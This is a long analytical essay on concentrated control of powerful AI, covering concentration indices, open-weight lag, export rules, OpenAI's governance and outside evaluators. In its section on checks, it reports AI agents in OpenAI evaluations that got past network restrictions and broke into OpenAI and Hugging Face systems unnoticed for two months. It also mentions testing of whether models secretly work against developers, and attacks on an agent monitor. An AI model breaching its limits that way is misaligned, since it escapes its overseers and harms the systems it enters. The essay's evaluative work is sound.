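# Concentrated Control of Powerful AI and What Pooling the World's Data Changes

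## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report is the first assessment by the panel, a body of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The systems' abilities come from training on text, images and code that people in many countries produced.

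People hold two opposing opinions about these facts. Some believe that whoever controls a powerful AI system gains great power over others and answers to almost nobody for using it. Others reply that AI built on data from all over the world spreads its benefits widely, so it matters less that it has few owners. Each opinion combines several factual claims with a judgement, and the claims need to be tested separately.

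### The two arguments in steps

The argument from concentrated control runs as follows.

1. A few actors control the most powerful AI systems.
2. Little can check those actors.
3. Control of such a system gives power over everyone else.
4. So a few people hold unchecked responsibility for decisions that affect everyone.

Control here means the practical ability to decide how to train an AI system, who may use it, what it will do and when to stop it. Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold control, or an input such as computing power. A check is someone else's power to learn of a decision, to challenge it, and to block, reverse or punish it. Unchecked responsibility is the power to make a decision that nobody else can review, block or punish.

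Concentrated control is different from unchecked control. If one company runs a country's whole electricity grid, but a regulator sets its prices and can revoke its licence, control is concentrated but checked. Control is unchecked but not concentrated when it is split among fifty private armies with no court above them.

The premise about power needs more support than it usually gets. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Running a popular chatbot does not automatically give an actor that ability. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, offers one possible link between AI and power: large undertakings have always needed many willing people, and a workforce of AI systems would remove the need to persuade them. One party's gain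 in control also does not always come at another's expense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at the same time.

How much power the speaker has in mind also matters. Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme only if AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority, and the result becomes too entrenched to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The conclusion about unchecked responsibility can be true even if none of this happens. For example, a company already has a good deal of unchecked responsibility if it decides, with no outside review, what its chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people about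 their medicines.

The counter-claim has the same number of steps.

1. The systems learn from the whole world's data.
2. Pooling that data makes the systems useful to more people.
3. So the benefits spread.
4. So concentrated control matters less.

Pooled data is data from many countries, languages or communities that a developer brings together to train or adjust an AI system. A contributor is any person, community, institution or country whose data is in the pool.

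The last step needs a further premise, and people who make the argument rarely say which one they mean. They may mean that people who gain enough have little left to complain about, or that an owner who earns money by serving everyone has a reason to treat everyone decently. Or they may mean that the owner needs the contributors, who could withhold their data if he behaved badly. Neither compensation nor good incentives change who has control. The power to withhold data would check the owner, but only if contributors can use it in practice, which is a question of fact.

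### How developers build a model, and who decides

To build a model, developers first gather enormous amounts of text, images and code, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and unwanted material, then convert the rest into a form that software can process. The developer chooses the sources, the filters and the mix of languages. The people who wrote the text usually have no part in these choices, unless the developer needs a licence from them.

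The next step is training. The software runs through billions or trillions of examples, and each time the model's prediction is off, it adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the next prediction a little closer. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power used to train and run AI is usually called compute. Chip makers and data centre owners can refuse to supply it to a developer, and governments can restrict those suppliers.

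A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. In 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language model only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. Someone leaked them a week later, and they have been on public file-sharing networks ever since (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). Meta still legally owned the model, but it no longer decided who could use it.

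A newly trained language model is good at continuing a text but not very good at answering a request, so developers adjust it further, often with human feedback. People score the model's answers, and more training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The developer hires these raters, writes their instructions and decides what the finished model should refuse to do. These choices strongly affect how the model treats its users.

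The developer also decides how people get access to a model. It can keep the weights on its servers and let people send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the model. The developer then sets the price, decides who may have an account, and can change or withdraw the model at any time. It can also keep its best model for its own staff. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and adapt the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

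The United Nations panel rates outsiders' control as none for proprietary models, medium for open-weight models, and maximum only for the rare projects that conduct all of their development in the open. The medium rating makes sense because someone with the weights can adapt the model but cannot reproduce it, and has no say over the next one. Concentrating control is dangerous, but spreading it by publishing weights also carries a risk, because it makes misuse harder to limit. The panel rates a proprietary developer's ability to limit misuse as the highest available, though still insufficient, and an open-weight developer's as almost none.

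The developer has the largest say at nearly every step, and most developers are private firms. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the panel's figures.

### Three meanings of responsibility

In November 2025, the CBS journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In a later interview, he said that the power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

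Amodei has a stake in how people interpret such remarks. When Anthropic warned of an AI-run cyberattack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening legislators into regulating open models out of existence. But the admission is true whatever his motive, since no electorate chose either man. It is also narrower than it sounds, because regulators and courts can still stop an unelected executive, such as the head of a bank.

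Amodei used "responsibility" to mean being the one who decides. The word can also mean answerability, the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to an explanation, or liability, the duty to bear a legal or financial consequence for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of answerability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In this account, an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, such as a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. The forum may question and judge the actor, and may be able to have it punished. Each case requires settling who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. Liability can exist without any of this. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for harm even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong.

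So one person can have much responsibility in one sense and little in another, and AI tends to widen that difference. Decisions reach further because many products run on the same model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through APIs, so a mistake at one of them can affect many products at once.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described why answerability and liability tend to shrink, and Cooper and colleagues bring her reasons up to date. One of their hypothetical examples, slightly expanded here, shows all of these reasons. An AI system checks photographs of skin for cancer and is right 94% of the time. It misses a patient's tumour, and she wants to know who will answer for it.

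One firm collected the images, another trained the underlying model, a third adapted it and a clinic installed it, so each can blame the others. Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. The engineers can attribute the miss to a bug or to the expected 6% error rate. The clinic can blame the computer, although a computer can't be held responsible. The supplier may disclaim liability in its terms of service and cite trade secrets to keep auditors out, so it keeps the rights of an owner while avoiding the responsibilities.

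The firms that built the system still make all the decisions they made before, including which images to train on next and what error rate to accept. So responsibility, in the sense of having the decision, can grow while answerability and liability shrink.

This outcome is not inevitable. Cooper and colleagues note that computer scientists came to expect developers to find and correct unfair discrimination by algorithms, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable glitch. Strict liability would also help, because it makes whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pay for it, however many people were involved.

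### Who benefits and who decides

In an invented case, one woman owns a free messaging app that everyone in a town uses. Parents arrange lifts on it, the clinic sends out appointments, and the football club depends on it. She makes little money from it. One Monday she bans groups of more than fifty people, which shuts down the football club's main group, and starts charging the clinic. Nobody can appeal. Until then, the town had received nearly all the benefit of the app but had never had any control over it.

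Seger and colleagues find the same confusion in talk of "democratising" AI. People use the phrase for spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits or its governance. The first three concern access to AI or to the money it makes, while governance concerns who influences decisions about AI, including whether wide access is a good idea. The public can also have influence over AI without having wide access to it. An AI tool for discovering drugs could also help someone design a chemical weapon, so the public might well vote to let only a few licensed laboratories run it, while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

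Critics of concentrated control over AI often accept that many people can still benefit from the technology. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, accepts that concentrated power can make advanced AI widely available, but finds that power most troubling where people cannot understand a decision, get it reviewed, negotiate terms or change provider. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which AI makes nearly everyone rich but leaves them with no political say, and they stay comfortable only as long as the powerful allow it.

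Wider use of AI can even deepen dependence. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) gives the example of a country whose own firms build its data centres but still rely on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The country has more AI but not necessarily more control over it. McNeil concludes that spreading AI and reducing concentration are different goals, and that the way the UN pursues the first may work against the second.

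The two questions are connected in some ways, and these connections are the best support for the counter-claim. Seger and colleagues mention that a chatbot can help people with little schooling write a formal complaint, a benefit that also makes a check easier to use. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that access may also narrow the gap in ability between the controllers and everyone else if competition stays strong and everyone can get good models. Such effects have to be shown case by case, and a large number of users is not enough to establish them.

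### What would count for or against each premise

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A few actors control the most powerful systems | The same few firms hold the chips, the weights and the access to leading models | Many independent developers reach the frontier, or open-weight models match the best closed ones |
| Little can check them | Outsiders know only what firms choose to disclose, and cannot block a release | A regulator, court or board has stopped or reversed a major decision against the firm's wishes |
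| Control gives power over everyone else | Controllers get their way against resistance, and nobody can undo the result | Users switch, rivals catch up and public institutions hold firm |
| The systems learn from the whole world's data | Most languages and communities have a substantial place in the training data | A few languages and countries supply nearly all of it |
| Pooling makes the systems useful to more people | Adding a community's data improves results for that community | Results stay flat, or improve for some groups and worsen for others |
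| The benefits spread | Contributors receive money, products or access that they actually use | Most of the gain stays with the owners and with countries that were already rich |
| Concentrated control therefore matters less | Contributors can use their position to change a decision | People gain from the systems and still cannot alter anything the owners decide |

The evidence will usually be mixed. For instance, UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said at the launch of the panel's report that AI's benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. If he is right, the premise would hold in some countries but not others.

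The questions also have a natural order. Nobody can test a check without knowing whose decisions it is supposed to restrain, so the first question is who is in control, followed by who can stop them and then whether their control could become lasting power. For the counter-claim, the first question is whose data is in the pool, followed by whether it improves the systems for those people and then who receives the gain. The question of who decides comes last, because giving contributors a real say over the systems would supply the link that the counter-claim lacks.

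## Measuring how few actors control powerful AI

Anyone measuring how few actors control powerful AI first has to choose which layer of the industry to examine and which actors to count. The next steps are to calculate each actor's share and then assess how easily users could switch to an alternative. People who skip the first two steps may cite an accurate figure to support a claim it has little to do with.

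### Choosing a layer and a unit

The layers of the AI supply chain run from the machines that print circuits onto silicon, through chips and data centres, to the models and the sale of access to them. The United Nations panel found the tightest bottlenecks near the start, where one supplier has 80% or more of the world market at several steps. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Further along, the three largest firms in each market together have over 60% of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), cloud computing and the sale of models through APIs.

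The actors to count can be countries, firms, or the people who make decisions inside a firm, depending on the decision being studied. Countries are the right unit for export bans, because governments impose them. Firms are the right unit for prices and for what a chatbot refuses to do. A handful of executives may decide whether to release a risky model, and market shares don't show how many people that decision depends on. Counting them requires finding out whose consent is needed. If a founder holds most of the votes in a company, that may be one person, even if the board has many directors.

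The panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. That year, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of notable models.

### Working out the index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by squaring each owner's percentage share and adding the squares. The index is 10,000 (100²) if one owner has everything, and 100 if a hundred owners have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, which makes sense here because ten owners with 1% each usually can't do what one owner with 10% can.

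For compute, the sum is

75² + 15² + 10² = 5,625 + 225 + 100 = 5,950.

This calculation treats the rest of the world as one country. If dozens of countries share that 10%, the last term is close to zero and the index falls to about 5,850, so it is about 5,900 either way.

The model figures are counts, so they first have to become percentages of the total, 107:

55.14² + 32.71² + 12.15² ≈ 3,040 + 1,070 + 148 = 4,258.

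Splitting up the rest of the world brings this down to about 4,110, so 4,200 is a fair round figure.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal owners who would produce the same score. That is 1.7 countries for compute and 2.4 for models. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Those guidelines are about firms competing for customers, so the comparison with countries is loose.

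The model count gives a minor model the same weight as the best one in the world. The compute figures leave out unknown clusters, and they record where a cluster is, which may not be where its users are. Recording location rather than use can change the result a lot. The panel's figures put the United States ahead of China by five to one, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, compares the compute that the leading labs in each country can use, including what Chinese labs rent abroad, and gives a ratio of about sixteen to one. An index for those two groups of labs alone would be close to 8,900.

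### Rivals that share a country or a supplier

An index of 5,900 would measure one actor's control only if the United States acted as one, which it usually doesn't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are all American and compete with one another. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute each of them was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

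| Developer | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The index for these five is about 2,220, equivalent to four and a half equal owners. The intervals are wide, and DeepMind may well have used more than OpenAI, but this uncertainty affects the index less than the ranking. If DeepMind's figure varies across its interval while the others stay fixed, the index remains between about 2,200 and 2,450.

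A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only five developers. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top labs, so an index covering every user would be lower, although the top labs may take a much larger share of compute within a few years.

A figure for a whole country overstates any single firm's control, while a figure for one firm can understate it, because rivals often depend on the same supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the largest share,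 with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed, while the others mostly buy from Nvidia.

When one actor gains control over two shares, a and b, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If Google could dictate how Anthropic used its computing power, their shares would count as one, and the index for the five labs would rise from 2,220 to about 3,220. That is far too high as an estimate of actual concentration, since Anthropic rents from several suppliers and a supplier bound by a contract can't simply give orders. How much a shared supplier matters depends on whether it could cut off or redirect a customer in practice. At the steps where one company has 80% of the market, its share alone puts the index at 6,400 or more.

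*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes the same point about the products people see. Counting brands would miss that several models may all depend on one cloud provider, one chip supplier or one platform that brings them to users.

### How easily users could switch

The index does not measure how easily customers can leave, so that has to be assessed separately. A firm with 20% of a market may have a stronger hold over its customers than a firm with 40%, if the smaller firm's customers can't leave and the larger firm's customers can leave in an afternoon.

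Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to summarise patient notes. Switching to a rival's model might take only a few lines of code, but the hospital would again have to check the summaries for errors, train its nurses on the software and take it through a security review. If both models run on the same cloud service, switching wouldn't help in a dispute with the cloud provider.

There is plenty of evidence that customers have cheap alternatives, and no lab has a secure lead in compute. A Mozilla report from September 2026 found Chinese open-weight models "drastically cheaper to use" than the American frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. The United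 Nations panel warns that firms in a concentrated market can charge far more than their costs, but cheap rivals make that harder.

Most AI spending has not yet moved to lower-priced developers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A low price also gives customers no say in how a developer trains its model or what the model refuses to do, so they can only leave or threaten to leave.

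The source of a sales figure also matters. The previous section's estimate that three companies supply 88% of the language-model use businesses buy through APIs matches a figure from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its survey is worth following up, but the panel's "over 60%" is safer to use until someone without a financial stake confirms the higher figure.

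### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models are probably the best evidence against the claim that a few actors control powerful AI, because a developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded. The strength of this evidence depends on how close open-weight models are in capability to the best closed models.

The usual measure is how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days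 behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Comparing one model's lag on its release day with another's lag weeks after release can easily mislead people, even by accident.

Most other measurements give gaps longer than three months. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. For cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October. The British government's AI institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The gap therefore seems wider for some of the skills that matter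 most to security.

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on another index from the company whose scores Raschka used. Part of that difference comes from newly added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

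### What export rules and limits on distillation are doing to the gap

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers may owe much of their progress to the American companies they compete with. One channel is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation makes up about 6.5 months of the American labs' lead. As ChinaTalk explains the reasoning, sixteen times as much compute should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, given how abilities have grown with compute in the past. The observed lead is six or seven months, and distillation would account for the difference.

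The evidence behind that estimate is thin and relies on a few published experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain even more than IFP estimates, because they can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for far less.

American companies have been making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest answers. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and a rival can train on those. Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since it publicly argues for limits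 on distillation and tighter export controls, both of which would slow its competitors.

The US government is meanwhile restricting compute. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on compute, because they interfere with the later training that improves an existing model. A shortage of compute would do more damage to the long initial training runs that a new flagship model needs.

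Anonymous sources describe the first signs of delay. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, missed a planned November release of its next flagship, partly because of safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and one source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Z.AI and DeepSeek are less exposed than Moonshot because they have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, though the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training.

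None of this shows clearly in the scores yet. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on its release in July, and the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the gap could grow to about nine months. As a rough check, Raschka's method gives a lag of about 300 days, or ten months, if nobody releases a better open-weight model before July 2027. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that no other open-weight developer improves on Kimi K3.1 Pro either.

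The export rule also shows when to use the country figure. One American agency can delay a model that a company in Beijing is training in a third country, because the data centres there run on advanced American chips. For that decision the United States does act as a single actor, and an index of 5,900 for compute may even be too low.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead. A similar correction would lengthen Raschka's three-month lag to about five months.

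Developers sometimes release a model to chosen partners first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla, for example, used it to strengthen the Firefox browser. Anthropic had good reason to restrict access, since 80,000 Hours describes Mythos as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. But Anthropic also decided who got the early protection, and a bank or hospital that wasn't selected had to wait.

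Measuring control over the strongest models therefore requires knowing when each one first became available to the developer's staff, to its partners, and to everyone else. Until partners can use a model, one firm has all the access to it, so the model's concentration index is 10,000, the maximum, however competitive the public market looks. These dates are hard to find because developers need not announce models they keep for internal use.

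These intervals may get longer. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, and leading developers have already begun holding back models that exceed risk thresholds. The developers set those thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies them.

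## Testing whether anyone can check those in control

Even if a developer sets its own thresholds for releasing a model, other people may be able to overrule it. Directors, employees, customers, judges and officials all have some power over AI companies, but much of it exists only on paper. Anyone judging the claim that developers have unchecked responsibility therefore needs a way to tell which powers would work in practice.

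### A test for a real check

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) poses three questions for any organisation that builds or uses advanced AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when developers build systems faster than anyone can check them?

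An answer counts only if it names the person responsible for the decision, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the mechanism, the answer can say so instead.

Suppose a company announces that its safety committee carefully reviews every model before launch. That answer has none of the four. A better answer would be that a named head of risk has had the power to block any release since 1 March, and that she has reviewed eleven releases, four of which changed after she objected, and in June stopped one against the chief executive's wishes. The four changes are more informative than the one stop, because frequent stops can result from vigilant supervision or from careless work earlier.

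The question about time is based on a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI had the authority to stop the agents throughout, but for two months it didn't know the extent of what they were doing.

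Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if companies keep the decision records they recommend. But a journalist or a customer can apply the test without those tools. The test also needs to cover whether a stop lasted after someone used it.

### OpenAI's board and its founding promises

OpenAI is the best-documented attempt to build checks into an AI company from the start. In November 2015, Sam Altman wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that the bylaws would require board consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

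By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans in all areas. They began negotiating over a for-profit company. According to emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wanted to own more than half of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of up to sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

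In an email on 20 September 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They feared he would keep that control whatever his intentions at the time, and saw no reason to create a structure that would let him become a dictator when they could create one that prevented this. They also questioned Altman's motives and asked why the chief executive title mattered so much to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the talks collapsed.

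OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and it blacked out some passages. "Absolute" was also his opponents' word, whereas Musk had described his control as temporary. But his opponents' reasoning holds even if Musk was sincere, because a structure that is safe only under a trustworthy leader doesn't protect anyone if people have misjudged the leader.

Musk left OpenAI in 2018. The following year it created a capped-profit company controlled by its nonprofit. Few company boards have had stronger powers on paper than OpenAI's, which Altman later told Musk could even cancel all equity if safety required it.

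OpenAI's board tried to use its authority on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had helped fire him, lost their board seats.

The dismissal had named owners, a date and a stop that the board used, so it would have passed most of the test on the first day. It failed because the board could not run the company without its staff. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had rejected Musk's view that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because they expected the company to become more important than any individual. Six years later, the staff's threat to leave decided the outcome and kept the chief executive in place.

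In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which gives a safety and security committee the power to halt a model's release. The committee would pass the test if it halted a release that management wanted and the halt stayed in force.

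Musk's lawsuit could have led to a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken the founding promises. He accused them of betraying a charitable mission and asked the court to remove Altman from the board. After a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge accepted their finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises.

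### Staff, customers and rivals

Employees learn of risks before anyone else, and their warnings have stopped at least one release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

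But staff who object have little protection. In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

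Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside the company. Either way, other employees may have a reason to avoid talking to evaluators if they don't know which conversation could get them fired. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection they want for objectors to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment.

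Employees have also acted across companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* discusses a letter in which 1,224 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now, and the letter gives them no veto over their employers. But executives will find it harder to dismiss the concern as outsiders' ignorance.

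Customers can refuse to buy, but switching costs weaken that threat. A hospital that changes supplier also doesn't stop the original developer from training its next model. A very large customer can do more, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Competition limits what a developer can charge, but it also makes pausing harder. A company that slows its own work doesn't slow anyone else's, so it may lose its lead without making the world safer. Investors may add to the pressure, but they evidently don't punish every pause. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced a delay in training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though the delay was short and one day's trading can have many causes. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion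 in eleven months, but their argument that so much capital will prevent companies from slowing down goes too far.

### Delays that companies impose on themselves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

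Altman said OpenAI also had to pause its own model training because of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's delay does well on the four requirements because it has a named owner, a date, a number and a stop in use. It still isn't a check, because a check requires someone else to hold the power, and Amodei decided when training would stop and will decide when it resumes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify.

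Amodei agrees that voluntary restraint is not enough. He wants the law to require independent testing and to let regulators block commercial releases, and even internal training, if the risks are unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The Decoder reports that he takes the American aviation regulator as his model. The details of his proposal are worth examining because an established company could benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow, though such a regulator would also have power over Anthropic.

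### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It instead shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

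Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

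OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

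OpenAI had accepted real scrutiny from outsiders even before it signed those agreements. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

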